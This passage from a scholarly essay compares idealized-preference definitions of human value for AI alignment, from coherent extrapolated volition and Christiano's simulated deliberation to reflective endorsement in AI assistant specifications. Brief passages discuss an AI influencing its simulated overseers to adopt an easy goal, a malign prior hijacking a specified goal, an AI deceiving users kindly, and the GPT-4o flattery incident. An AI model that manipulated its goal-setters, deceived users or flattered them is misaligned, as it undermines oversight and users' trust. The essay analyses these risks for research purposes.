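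The programmers could also appoint a *last judge*, a person who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted and could veto it but not change it. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that a judge would be necessary, and he pointed out that one might say no out of disgust, as an American from 1800 might have done on seeing interracial marriage in the year 2000. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the similar example of ancient Greeks horrified by a future without glorious deaths in battle.

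If the judge says no, the extrapolation may have gone wrong, or the judge may be like the American from 1800, and the answer alone doesn't show which. A last judge is a sensible protection against programming mistakes, but it gives an ordinary person's choice authority over the idealized one. That is hard to reconcile with defining people's values by the idealized choice.

### How far to go, and in what order

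Yudkowsky's proposal answers the three earlier questions unevenly. The extrapolated choice has authority because it develops out of the person's own mind, through changes that the person would endorse. It is relevant to the actual person because they could come to agree with it. Yudkowsky relies mainly on medium-distance results, which would seem obvious to the person only after long education and argument. Railton's adviser instead imagines being in the actual person's place.

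The favoured conditions are less definite, because the clauses list ways to improve a person without specifying how far to go or which improvement to make first. Yudkowsky would let the AI vary how far it extrapolates and try two orders of evaluation, looking for a combination that produces agreement. If none did, the AI should conclude that humanity doesn't want anything in this sense, and stop.

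The order can matter even for one person learning two facts. Suppose Dana gives rest and pleasure a weight of 1 each. One fact is that her coffee at four shortens her sleep by forty minutes. The other is that she enjoys this coffee more than anything else in her day. When she learns a fact about a value she currently cares about at least as much as the other, that value's weight doubles. If she currently cares about it less, she ignores the fact.

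| Order of learning | Weights after the first fact | Weights after the second fact | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep, then enjoyment | Rest 2, pleasure 1 | Rest 2, pleasure 1 | Decaf |
| Enjoyment, then sleep | Rest 1, pleasure 2 | Rest 1, pleasure 2 | Coffee |

Both Danas end up knowing the same facts. More thinking doesn't make them agree, because going over the facts again would only make their weights differ more.

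Ideal *beliefs* don't have this problem. If Dana updates the probability of a hypothesis $h$ by Bayes' rule after learning $a$ and $b$, the order makes no difference, because

$$P(h)\,P(a \mid h)\,P(b \mid h, a) = P(h)\,P(b \mid h)\,P(a \mid h, b).$$

We have no comparable rule for how facts should change what someone cares about. If we called it a bias that Dana disregards some facts, and made every fact count, both weights would double and she would be indifferent between coffee and decaf. But we would need a reason to call it a bias, since Dana might say she was sensibly concentrating on what mattered most to her. Real people may be a little like her. In Slovic and Tversky's experiments, people who rated the arguments before choosing tended to choose differently from those who chose first.

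A similar question arises when an AI combines many people's wishes. Yudkowsky expects extrapolation to increase agreement, because many disputes rest on different guesses about facts. In the discussion around *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, others expect further extrapolation to make agreement harder. One commenter would therefore extrapolate only what people agree on now.

### A target for action

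A definition of what Dana values has to account for cases where the two orders lead to different choices. Yudkowsky can reply that he is describing something for an AI to do, and that the AI can leave a decision open when the result is unpredictable. After simulating both orders, the AI would find that Dana could choose either drink, and would let her choose for herself.

Arbital develops this reply. After extrapolation, almost everyone might agree that they don't want an AI to turn them into paperclips, while disagreeing about pizza toppings. The AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and stay out of the disagreement about toppings. Some people's preferences about toppings go in a circle, like those of Thoma's flat-hunter. An AI could still help such a person by offering all the toppings at once, or by letting them choose and making sure the pizza isn't poisonous. It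 might also predict what they would ask for after learning that their preferences were circular, but if the answer depended heavily on how someone explained the circle to them, the AI could go back to the simpler methods.

This answer works well for pizza, where several choices are acceptable and the AI can safely do very little. *Why we need a theory of human values* considers extreme situations in which people's actual choices, stated preferences, regrets and extrapolated volitions all conflict. To act in such a situation, an AI would need a way to decide which of these to follow, and the post argues that this requires a theory of what human values are.

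Arbital also recommends that programmers be suspicious if their method finds no agreement even about the paperclips, since they have probably chosen a silly way to extrapolate. This advice is sensible, but following it means judging an idealization map partly by whether it gives an answer the programmers already accept.

The reply is also unavailable to anyone who uses extrapolation to define value. Arbital's companion page defines what is right, for a given person at a given moment, as the result of extrapolating that person's mind. If extrapolating Dana's mind gives two results, anyone using this definition needs a reason to prefer one or has to accept that there is no single answer. The page suggests ruling out some results by using conditions that the person would endorse to exclude arguments that merely change people's minds, such as a spiral pattern that hacks the brain. But Dana might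 not endorse any condition about which true fact she should hear first.

The rule for combining people's wishes also needs care. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky accepted an objection by Thomas Cederborg to a rule under which people's representatives bargain, and a randomly chosen one decides everything if they fail to agree. Suppose 1 per cent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and this would be 100 times as bad as the best outcome would be good. If the other 99 per cent all want that best outcome, failing to agree is worth

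$$0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 100 = -0.01$$

to them. They would do better to give the 1 per cent everything in exchange for a promise not to create the hell. Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who could miss this problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to carry out his proposal.

*Positive Alignment* (2026) drops the assumption that human flourishing must extrapolate to a coherent end point. It proposes aiming for more immediate improvements among many people and AI systems with different goals.

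### Whether extrapolation already assumes good reasoning

*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) argues that developers should hold AI systems to standards of accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness, whatever people prefer. Kazeev and Phan agree with Yudkowsky that people's present preferences are a poor target. But they object that his proposal is "volitional all the way down", because what people would want remains the test of what is correct. An AI following his proposal would deceive people kindly if it concluded that their idealized selves would approve. Kazeev and Phan would forbid this even if the AI's conclusion was right.

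They also argue that extrapolation already depends on accuracy and competence, since the AI must improve people's knowledge and thinking before it can determine what they want. They say developers can test both today, for example by scoring an AI's forecasts.

They are right about accuracy. "Knew more" means knowing more truths, and whether the diamond is in box B doesn't depend on anyone's wishes. This is an assumption about good reasoning, but a modest one that doesn't determine what Fred should want.

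Competence is harder to test independently. Kazeev and Phan would judge advice by its results. They acknowledge that someone has to choose which results count, and say that the user's goal normally determines this. An AI could use that test to improve Dana's reasoning only if it already knew her goal, because her coffee at four is a good choice if she wants a pleasant afternoon but a poor one if she wants to sleep.

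## Christiano's simulated deliberation

An AI system could avoid judging Dana's reasoning by letting her think for as long as she likes and then asking for her goals. Christiano (2012) turned this idea into a mathematical definition in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general approach *indirect normativity*, and *Approval directed agents* explains it as describing what is good "by describing how to tell what is good". Yudkowsky's proposal also fits that description, but he left open how far to extrapolate people and in what order, and Christiano wanted a definition without such gaps.

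### From a virtual room to a goal

The definition has three parts:

1. A mathematical model of one person's brain, $h$, which determines what that person would do in response to anything they might see or hear.
2. A mathematical description of a virtual environment, $E$, in which the person has an extremely powerful computer and a vast amount of time.
3. A rule for reading the person's final output as a utility function, $U$, which scores possible futures much as a reward function scores actions.

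Suppose the person is Dana. The simulated Dana can read, run experiments, simulate other people to argue with, and think for thousands of years. When she has decided what matters, she writes down $U$, and the real AI tries to make $U$ as high as it can.

The AI only has to reason about what the result of this simulation would be, since running it would take far too long. In the same way, a mathematician can tell that $7^{10^{100}}$ ends in a 1 without doing the multiplication, because the last digits of the powers of 7 repeat every four steps. An AI might be confident that the simulated Dana wouldn't ask for everyone's death, but much less confident about her answers to harder questions.

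Working out what matters could take philosophers centuries. Christiano thought that people facing a possible catastrophe could reasonably focus on surviving it and leave the philosophy to someone with more time. He didn't consider his proposal an adequate way to control a powerful AI, but as far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

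### Finding Dana among the programs

The first part of the definition needs a model of Dana's brain, but nobody can yet scan a brain in enough detail to supply one. One could instead record a great deal of what she sees and does, and define $h$ as the simplest program that fits the recordings.

*Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) had already described problems with this. If the laws of physics are simple, the shortest program that fits Dana's behaviour may be a simulation of the whole universe plus directions for finding her in it. That program could predict her typing perfectly, but it has no separate model of Dana to put in a virtual room.

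*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* adds a stranger candidate, a program that simulates beings in another universe. Those beings might have a reason to simulate ours, and the program could then predict Dana by reading off their simulation of her. If they knew that someone was using the program to define an AI's goal, they could copy Dana faithfully in every recorded situation and then write a utility function that suited them.

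Averaging over many programs instead of trusting the shortest one gives some protection. Let $M$ be a predictor that gives each program $P$ a weight of $2^{-K(P)}$, where $K(P)$ is the program's length in bits. If $P^*$ is a good model of Dana, then for any recordings $x$,

$$M(x) \ge 2^{-K(P^*)}\,P^*(x), \quad\text{so}\quad -\log_2 M(x) \le -\log_2 P^*(x) + K(P^*).$$

The left side of the second inequality measures how badly $M$ predicted the recordings, and it is at most $K(P^*)$ bits higher than the same measure for the good model. The discussion around *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* points out that a similar guarantee holds when we limit the programs' length and running time, which makes the calculation possible in principle.

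This guarantee covers only what somebody observes. If $M$ mispredicts Dana's typing on Tuesday, Tuesday's recording lowers the weight of the programs responsible. But there are no recordings from the virtual room, so a program that matches Dana until she enters it never loses weight, even if its later predictions are wrong.

This resembles the failure of simplicity that Armstrong and Mindermann described, except that the competing programs here make different predictions about what Dana's brain would do in a given environment. Better measurements of her brain could help to settle which is right. The fruit-lover and cake-lover accounts, however, predict the same behavior in every situation.

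### Asking instead of inferring

Once we have $h$, we don't have to separate Dana's values from her errors, because Christiano leaves that to her. She can write a utility function that favours decaf if she decides that the coffee at four is a mistake, or one that favours the coffee if she decides that it's worth the bad nights.

*Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* shows what inferring her values from her brain would involve. Like Christiano's proposal, it defines an AI's goal in fully technical terms. It assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the brains in it. But it has the AI attribute beliefs and values to each brain, starting with a search for the decision algorithm whose steps match the brain's causal processes and which best compresses its behaviour. The matching requirement improves on using behaviour alone, since a planner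 that ignores its reward function would have trouble matching a brain that represents goals and uses them. Unlike Christiano's, however, the method needs a theory of what makes a brain state a value. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart* prefers Christiano's 2012 design because it takes less of a position on metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true.

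The design also assumes less about rationality than the other definitions. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives "what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions" as an example of the general approach. Christiano's simulated person is Dana, with her habits and blind spots, rather than a rational agent in that sense. Any improvement has to come from what she does with her time.

A rational planner appears only at the end, when the AI maximizes the expected value of $U$. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano considers delegating this step too. The AI could use a function $U'(a)$, which scores each possible action by how good the person would judge it after idealized reflection, instead of $U(w)$, which scores the resulting world. The person would then also decide how to choose under uncertainty. Christiano leaves open whether this is a satisfactory alternative, since maximizing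 the expected value of $U(w)$ might be a useful principle for organizing an AI system.

We still need one normative assumption, that what Dana writes down expresses what she values. As with Fred's choice of box, we can compute $U$ without choosing between planner–reward pairs, but we have to reject the reversed pair before calling $U$ her values.

The assumption concerns a single, carefully considered statement, but the simulated Dana makes that statement under unusual pressure. We don't expect people to be completely honest about their values in a courtroom or a political debate, and Dana knows that her answer may determine the future of the world. She might write what she thinks a good person would write, or give in to the simulated friends she has been arguing with. She also has to translate her values into mathematics, and she could make a mistake that goes unnoticed even if she has thought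 clearly about coffee and sleep.

### Furnishing the room

Christiano's definition requires choosing one environment from many possible ones. Dana could be alone or with a thousand colleagues, and she might or might not be able to edit her own brain. We could stop her after a century, or let her continue until her opinions seem settled. That last rule is less neutral than it sounds, because opinions can also settle when someone stops listening to objections.

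Dana can redesign the environment herself, so our first choice of environment matters less if most reasonable starting points lead to similar results, but nobody knows whether they do. The commenter who preferred Christiano's design also suggests that people's moral views depend heavily on their surroundings, particularly on how they compete for status. Some social circles reward people for never changing their minds. A simulated person from such a circle might immediately write down the views they arrived with, so having thousands of years to deliberate would make no difference.

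Someone even has to decide how the room connects to the AI. In one version of the design, the whole computation returns a single number, which the people inside could calculate by modelling the outside world, including the AI, and scoring what happens there. A reader worried that the AI could then influence its own goal, because the simulated people would be predicting its behaviour while deciding how to score it. The AI might act in whatever way would lead them to choose an easy standard. Another reader answered that the simulation should start with no input from the AI and shouldn't run a copy of it until the people inside understand the danger. This seems sensible, but somebody outside has to think of this rule about $E$ first.

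### Whether a process that can fail can define value

A commenter on Armstrong's post *Why we need a theory of human values* asked why Christiano's proposal couldn't take the place of such a theory. The simulated people would themselves be trying to work out what humans fundamentally value, in conditions chosen to help them. The commenter asked how anyone could expect to do better if those people's answer had nothing to do with the truth.

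Armstrong replied that he could describe how the process might fail. The people inside might choose a *siren world*, one that looks wonderful to anyone who inspects it but hides something terrible. Social pressure might distort their conclusions, or life in the simulation might twist them in unpredictable ways. He concluded that the process can't be the definition of human values, because we know how it could get them wrong.

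Armstrong can make this argument without a complete theory of his own, just as someone can see that "anything with four legs" is a bad definition of "chair" without having a perfect one. If Dana's values are by definition whatever the simulated Dana writes, then the simulated Dana can't be wrong about them, even if a cult has broken her. Someone could accept that consequence, but most people would say that the cult had changed what the simulated Dana wrote, not what is valuable to the actual Dana. Christiano's process, like the parliament of simulated selves, might still serve as a way to estimate Dana's values.

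One reply was that the simulated people can discuss these failures too. They could develop a theory of how deliberation goes wrong, run parts of their deliberation in quarantine, and study those parts from outside. Failures that people can fix by noticing them would then tend not to happen, because the simulated people could foresee them.

A rough calculation shows how much this could help. Suppose that in each simulated year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that something permanently corrupts the people's values. The chance that they get through 10,000 years is

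$$0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.00005.$$

If they catch and reverse 99 of every 100 corruptions, it becomes

$$0.99999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.90.$$

So extra time is dangerous unless good repairs make it fairly safe. The conclusion that a long deliberation depends on its repairs doesn't depend on the figures, which are invented.

The calculation assumes that people can recognize corruption. Suppose that after a thousand years the simulated Dana no longer cares about sleep, friendship or food. An unaltered copy of the original Dana, kept in quarantine, would notice the change immediately, but she would have difficulty telling whether the simulated Dana had been corrupted or had learned something. Yudkowsky's last judge faces the same difficulty. The people inside the simulation can detect that their values have changed, but to call the change a failure they need a standard, which they must either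 bring with them or develop while they are changing.

Armstrong called the reply an "almost fully general counterargument", since it leaves every problem to wiser versions of ourselves. He had thought of some of these failures himself, and he didn't trust other idealized people to think of them, or to do so before altering themselves. Other people will think of failures he has missed, which is a reason to simulate many different people. But a larger group is also more exposed to social pressure unless someone designs it carefully in advance.

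Another commenter suggested a compromise in which we do enough thinking now to give the participants a core set of considerations, and they work out the rest. This wouldn't require a finished theory of human values. Armstrong agreed, and added that a theory would be a direct way to supply some of those considerations. His agreement shifts the dispute from whether the process can work to how much preparation it needs.

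The exchange ended with a challenge to the idea that it is better to prepare now: why trust ourselves to solve a problem if we can't trust our simulated successors to solve it? Armstrong answered that we understand the pressures on us better than those on simulated people, and that we agree more with our own present values than with theirs. He would therefore settle questions about values early and leave technical problems to the successors.

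His first reason is good, though it weakens if the simulated people can study their own situation for centuries. The second is less convincing by itself, because everyone agrees most with the values they currently have, and the simulated Dana could say the same about hers. A better reason to favour the present Dana is that the definition is supposed to be of *her* values. The simulated Dana has authority only if she developed from the present Dana in a way that preserved or improved what the present Dana cared about. If we have no idea what would count as preserving or improving it, we can't tell whether the simulated Dana has that authority, however long she has been thinking.

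### Shorter deliberations and nearer delegates

Later formal versions are meant to keep the deliberators closer to ordinary people. *Humans Consulting HCH* describes a person, say Dana, who answers a question with the help of a machine that perfectly imitates what Dana would do if asked. The imitated Dana can consult such a machine too, and so on. If every Dana asks the machine three questions and we stop after four rounds, the answer draws on $1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121$ Danas, each of whom has perhaps worked for an afternoon.

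No Dana spends a thousand years in a virtual room, so none has much time to become strange. They can also divide a problem too large for one person to consider. But all 121 share blind spots, and a mistake that Dana makes every afternoon would appear at every level. The result also depends on how the first Dana divides the question. *Humans Consulting HCH* calls the process the best precise model so far of "a human's enlightened judgment", and also "pretty problematic".

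*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report on getting AI systems to reveal what they know, includes another version. Today's Dana considers possible near futures and chooses a future self, or someone else, whose judgement she would trust. That person chooses the next delegate, and after many steps a delegate understands enough to evaluate the distant future. Today's Dana only has to judge nearby things, such as whether next month's Dana is safe and thinking freely.

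Christiano had two concerns about the 2012 definition. An AI capable of gaining power might still be unable to reason about such an abstract computation, and the simulated people would be so unlike real ones that they might reach bad conclusions. The delegates are meant to resemble people who will actually live in the real world under an AI's protection. A questioner noted that the chain could still lead to a future the AI considers very unlikely, where it might predict people poorly.

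Delegation also makes it less safe to assume that people report what they value, because the AI uses the delegates' answers to choose between futures. Suppose a later Dana discovers that something went badly wrong years before. If she reports it, the AI may choose a different future, in which case she and everyone she loves will never exist. Christiano acknowledged that she might keep quiet, and that it wasn't clear how to handle this. Even if she were well informed, calm and reasoning perfectly, she could still have a strong reason not to tell the AI what today's Dana would most want to know.

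## What users would endorse on reflection, as a standard for AI assistants

Developers appeal to idealized choice when they set out in documents how an AI assistant should behave. They refer to what users would endorse, regret or decide if they thought about it more. But an assistant has seconds to answer, so nobody can simulate centuries of the user's thought first.

### Informed preferences as a target

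The philosopher Iason Gabriel described this option in a 2020 paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, as following a person's *informed preferences*, meaning what they would want an AI system to do if they were rational and informed. The system could instead follow the person's instructions, the intentions behind them, or the preferences that the person's behaviour reveals. If Dana tells an assistant to order her usual coffee at four, an assistant with any of these other aims would probably order it, but one following her informed preferences might order decaf, because caffeine that late could keep her awake.

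Gabriel argued that developers should look for fair principles that people with very different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than make informed preferences the final target. He therefore uses reflection both to correct what one person wants and to justify the principles that govern everybody's assistant.

Researchers have often left such questions aside. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most leave values undefined and use preferences instead. They collected the papers by following citations to four influential works, mostly about training AI on human feedback, so the sample was likely to include many papers that start from preferences.

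### What the developers ask for

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a document it calls a constitution. The January 2026 version, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), applies the reflection standard to users' reliance on the assistant. Reliance is acceptable if it is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. But if they have said they want to improve their skills, simply handing over the code may be the wrong kind of help.

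This standard doesn't require the user to actually reflect. Claude estimates what they would endorse on reflection from what they have said and what it can "reasonably infer". Askell and colleagues also suggest that Claude draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom, which they take to include the view that flattery and isolation are harmful and that moralizing is disrespectful. Claude therefore has a default view of healthy reliance before it knows anything about a particular user. Most people would share that view, but it is still a normative assumption.

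They also limit this kind of inference. Claude should not assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and it should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with, Claude can object but should still try to fix it that way.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations that their instructions don't cover. In the passage on reflection, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI says it doesn't want a model that only follows instructions literally or seeks immediate approval, or one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

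The model should therefore consider what the user might want after learning a relevant fact, noticing a missed consequence or getting "an opportunity to think more deliberately". These are small, everyday versions of the improvements in coherent extrapolated volition. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user might later regret. The model can mention the possible regret and help the user think, but predicting that users will change their minds doesn't entitle it to act as if they already had.

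That restriction separates OpenAI's standard from a definition of value. Suppose the assistant is confident that Dana would delete her angry email if she thought about it. If her values are by definition what she would choose on reflection, sending the email goes against them. Under OpenAI's rule, the assistant's prediction gives it a reason to speak up, but Dana still decides whether to send the email. A reflective Dana would probably want the last word about her own emails, so a defender of the definition could reply that it also protects her decision. But OpenAI's rule protects that decision without first having to predict what she would want.

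Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have overdetermined answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The email seems easy in this way, since nearly everyone has regretted sending one. Suppose Dana has instead drafted a calm letter resigning from a secure job to become a painter. More time might give her second thoughts or rid her of the fear that had kept her in the job, and the assistant can't tell from common experience which to expect.

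In practice, the assistant first judges what the user would endorse on reflection, and its developer decides through training what counts as judging well. The user can then accept or reject the advice. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI's revision explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what people intend and prefer. A record that Dana regretted sending an angry email last March is useful evidence that she would regret sending this one. But it only shows how she felt after sending that email, and she might also have regretted keeping quiet.

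### Approval in the moment

Developers have far more evidence of what users like immediately than of what they would endorse on reflection. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made its model GPT-4o excessively flattering. *SpecEval* (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that an additional training signal, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT, had contributed to the problem. It also notes that OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged such flattery.

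A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer at that moment. Two users may give one to a flattering answer, one because they enjoy praise and the other because they give in to it despite wanting honest criticism. With more ratings, a model could get better at earning approval from both without learning which of them is making a mistake.

Ratings also depend on what people believe about the system they are rating. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one well away from it. A rater who expects the car to drive perfectly may prefer the cliff road. If the trained car turns out to be less skilful, that preference could send it over the edge. In the paper's study with human raters, priming people with different beliefs about a system's abilities had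 a statistically significant effect on their preferences.

They also define an ideal rater, whose beliefs about the system lead to the best policy that training on those ratings could produce. Suppose a risky action ends in either a gain of 1 or a loss of 1, and a safe action is worth 0. If the trained system would lose with probability $q$, the risky action is worth

$$(1-q) - q = 1 - 2q.$$

A rater who expects $q$ to be 0.2 values the risk at 0.6 and recommends taking it. If $q$ is actually 0.7, the risk is worth −0.4, and the rater's sincere recommendation makes the system worse.

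This ideal is precise because Dandekar and colleagues start from a true reward function and use it to evaluate the trained policy. Their ideal rater has better beliefs about the car, but the ideal doesn't show whether preferring the cliff road for its view is a mistake.

A company could compare immediate and considered judgements by asking the same users to rate an answer at once and again a month later. It should ask a second group only for the later rating, because people who have already praised an answer may want to stay consistent. If ratings fell mainly for flattering answers, the company would have good evidence that immediate approval favours flattery more than later judgement does. It would still need a reason to trust the later rating. Users can rate advice about a leaking pipe better a month later because they know by then whether the pipe still leaks, but someone who needed comfort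 on a bad evening may be better able to judge it that evening.

### Fixing the axioms first

Another response to unreliable ratings is to decide in advance what counts as a reasonable preference. In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) recommend *prescriptive* alignment, which starts from stated axioms instead of observed behaviour. They argue that people are fairly good at formulating rational axioms but rather bad at following them. This fits the experiments in which participants endorsed rules and then broke them.

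Rodemann and colleagues argue against relying on observation on statistical grounds. The people who supply ratings select themselves, some tend to agree with whatever they read, and some favour the first or last option on a list. Collecting a larger sample does not reduce these biases. A developer who adds no assumptions therefore implicitly treats the sample as fully sufficient, which they call "the strongest assumption of all".

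Transitivity is a natural axiom to begin with. Suppose a colleague has taken credit for Dana's work, and Dana is deciding between sending a blunt email, sending a polite one and saying nothing. She prefers the blunt email to the polite one because it is more honest, the polite email to saying nothing because it at least raises the issue, and saying nothing to the blunt email because it keeps the peace. Her preferences go in a circle, like those of Thoma's flat-hunter, and reversing any one of them would make them transitive.

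| Preference to reverse | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| Blunt over polite | Polite, silence, blunt |
| Polite over silence | Silence, blunt, polite |
| Silence over blunt | Blunt, polite, silence |

Each repair puts a different reply first, and knowing how strong the preferences are may not settle which repair to make. Suppose the assistant asks Dana about each pair on ten different days. She prefers the blunt email to the polite one seven times, the polite email to silence nine times, and silence to the blunt email six times. One sensible rule is to reverse the weakest preference, silence over blunt, which puts the blunt email first. Another is to count how often she chooses each option, which puts the polite email first with 3 + 9 = 12, ahead of the blunt one with 7 + 4 = 11 and silence with 1 + 6 = 7.

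Many developers already apply something like the second rule without saying so. They train a *reward model*, which learns from people's comparisons to give each answer a numerical score. Ranking answers by score is always transitive, even if people's comparisons are circular. If the scores are fitted with the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, and each pair is compared equally often, answers with more wins get higher scores.

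Transitivity also can't distinguish a ranking from its reverse. If "polite, silence, blunt" is transitive, so is "blunt, silence, polite". An assistant that made Dana's preferences consistent could still help her towards what she least wanted. Requiring transitivity therefore doesn't remove the planner–reward symmetry, and something else is needed to determine which end of the ranking is the top.

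Stated axioms are easier to dispute than learned ratings. Dana can read a rule and reject it, but she would have trouble finding a bias in millions of other people's ratings. For her to do this, a developer would have to publish both the axiom and the rule for repairing cycles. Rodemann and colleagues also allow axioms to use observations, so a developer could show Dana the cycle and let her choose the repair.

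### When the conversation changes the preference

Asking Dana to repair her own preferences assumes that the assistant's question doesn't determine the answer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people partly form their preferences through interaction, including with AI systems, and that asking about a preference is itself an intervention. They cite experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment when they read its survival rates but not when they read the equivalent death rates. Other studies have found that people's stated preferences depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them.

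Suppose the assistant asks Dana how her colleague will feel on reading the blunt email. She pictures this and decides to be polite. If it had asked how often the colleague has done this before, she would have counted four occasions and sent the blunt version. Both questions are fair and encourage reflection. The idealization map therefore depends on the conversation $c$ and can be written $I_c$. By choosing what to ask, the assistant influences which idealized Dana results.

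Checking with Dana later may not show which question was better. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that choosing can change preferences. People tend to think better of whatever they picked and worse of what they turned down, especially when their first preference was weak or uncertain. Dana might therefore be glad a month later whichever email she sent. An assistant that predicted she would endorse politeness and asked the first question could turn out to be right, but so could one that predicted the opposite and asked the second. If developers rewarded assistants for choices that users later endorse, both would score well.

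There are still limits to how far Dana's preferences can shift. She would probably resent losing the credit for her work no matter how a fair conversation went. The assistant's influence matters most where she is undecided, but people are also most likely to want help with those decisions.

Kanwal and Tran conclude that developers should govern how AI systems change people's preferences over time. They want those changes to be coherent, well grounded in evidence, protected from manipulation and endorsed on reflection. The last condition has the original problem, since the assistant may have shaped the endorsement too. The others offer some protection, because Dana or an outsider can check whether the assistant's facts were true and whether it hid anything relevant. Those checks don't depend on how Dana feels afterwards.

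Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object to the practice of correcting preferences because anyone who does it must decide what counts as "full information" and which conditions distort a choice. Preferences can't answer either question, so the answers have to rest on separate judgements about human flourishing and authenticity. The formal argument about idealization maps led to the same conclusion.

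Their alternative is to give AI systems "thick models of value", which represent the reasons behind a choice and separate values from fads and addictions. With such a model, an assistant might work out that a user who asks about health cares about vitality and joy rather than living as long as possible. It could also recognize that Dana likes the blunt email because she values honesty, and suggest a version that is just as honest but less hurtful. This seems much more useful than a ranking of three emails. But Edelman and colleagues want these models to pick out what most people would recognize as legitimate values, so the assistant might treat a user's unusual value as a fad. They also describe the approach as mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

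Developers could reduce an assistant's influence by having it ask how someone is deciding rather than what to decide. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* suggests asking whether a consequential decision should really be made quickly, alone or with the current information. Such questions mention neither email, but they aren't perfectly neutral. Anger tends to fade, so waiting overnight favours politeness.

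### The three questions for an assistant

OpenAI favours reflection with relevant information, awareness of consequences and time to think, but it doesn't specify how much of each, so the assistant has to decide case by case. A minute's thought may be enough for an email, but a week's thought about Dana's resignation letter could lead to a different answer than a year's.

The reflective choice gets its authority partly from the user's own standards, as when someone has said they want to become a better programmer, and partly from general views about what is good for people. These can conflict. Askell and colleagues want Claude to support a lonely user while showing that it cares about the user having other sources of support. A user might decide, after careful thought, that they prefer talking only to Claude. Claude would have to treat that decision either as the kind of reflection it should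 respect or as a sign of unhealthy dependence.

Under OpenAI's approach to the angry email, Dana hears the considerations, thinks about them and makes the choice herself, so the assistant needn't assume that an imaginary Dana's choice applies to the real one. This works only when the assistant can stop and ask. When it decides how much of a task to explain or which details to mention, it acts on its own estimate of what she would endorse, and she may never learn that there was a choice.

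## What the seven definitions share and where they differ

An assistant that estimates what Dana would endorse has to answer the same three questions as a philosopher's adviser or an economist's perfect reasoner.

| Definition | Which conditions does it favour? | What makes the choice authoritative? | What carries the result to other conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully informed adviser | Complete knowledge, unlimited imagination, faultless choice of means | The adviser makes no mistakes | The adviser imagines being in the person's place |
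| Purified preferences | Full attention, information, intelligence and self-control | The chooser has none of the limits that cause errors | Preferences that don't depend on context |
| Better-placed real choosers | Time to reconsider, or an expert's knowledge | A rule the person endorsed, or better information | Tastes that last, or that experts and others share |
| Fitted error model | The model of the person with its error settings switched off | The researcher listed those settings as errors | Tastes that stay fixed when the errors go |
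| Coherent extrapolated volition | More knowledge, faster thought, a character closer to the one the person wishes for, longer growing up together | The result develops out of the person's own mind | The person could come to agree with it |
| Simulated deliberation | A virtual room with vast time and computing power | The person writes the answer | The AI applies the written goal everywhere |
| Endorsement on reflection | Relevant facts, awareness of consequences, some time to think | The user's own standards, plus common views of what is good for people | The user decides, or the assistant estimates |

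The definitions differ most in what gives the idealized choice its authority. The adviser, the purified chooser and the fitted model have authority because they make no mistakes, so whoever builds them must first know what counts as a mistake. Extrapolation and simulated deliberation get theirs from a process that starts with the actual person, so accepting their results requires trusting that process. The experiments and the assistants rely a little on both sources of authority.

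### Whether an ideal chooser could be anti-rational

Suppose ideal Dana picks decaf. She may want decaf, or she may want coffee and reliably choose against what she wants. The formal version of the definition excluded the second explanation by giving the ideal chooser the rational planner $r$, which seems to assume the point in dispute.

A defender can deny that this is an assumption. If Dana's values are defined as what ideal Dana picks, Dana has no other values that ideal Dana could fail to serve. "Ideal Dana picks decaf, but Dana values coffee" is then a contradiction rather than a rival hypothesis. The metre worked the same way from 1889 to 1960, when it was defined as the length of a metal bar near Paris. A surveyor who announced that the bar was really 98 centimetres long would have misunderstood the word "metre", however good his instruments were.

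This reply succeeds against the reversed chooser because Armstrong and Mindermann's symmetry requires a reward function that exists independently of the choices, and the defender doesn't believe in one. The defender still has to decide what to count as valuing, since someone could consistently define Dana's values as the opposite of what an idealized Dana would choose. But it's hard to see what use that definition would have.

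Some writers in the table can't give this reply. Beck treats purified preferences as evidence of a person's good, and Bronnenberg and colleagues use pharmacists to estimate how much a brand really benefits other shoppers. In both cases, the better-placed chooser could be wrong about what benefits the person. Those who give the reply must accept whatever the ideal chooser picks, even what a simulated Dana writes after a cult has broken her.

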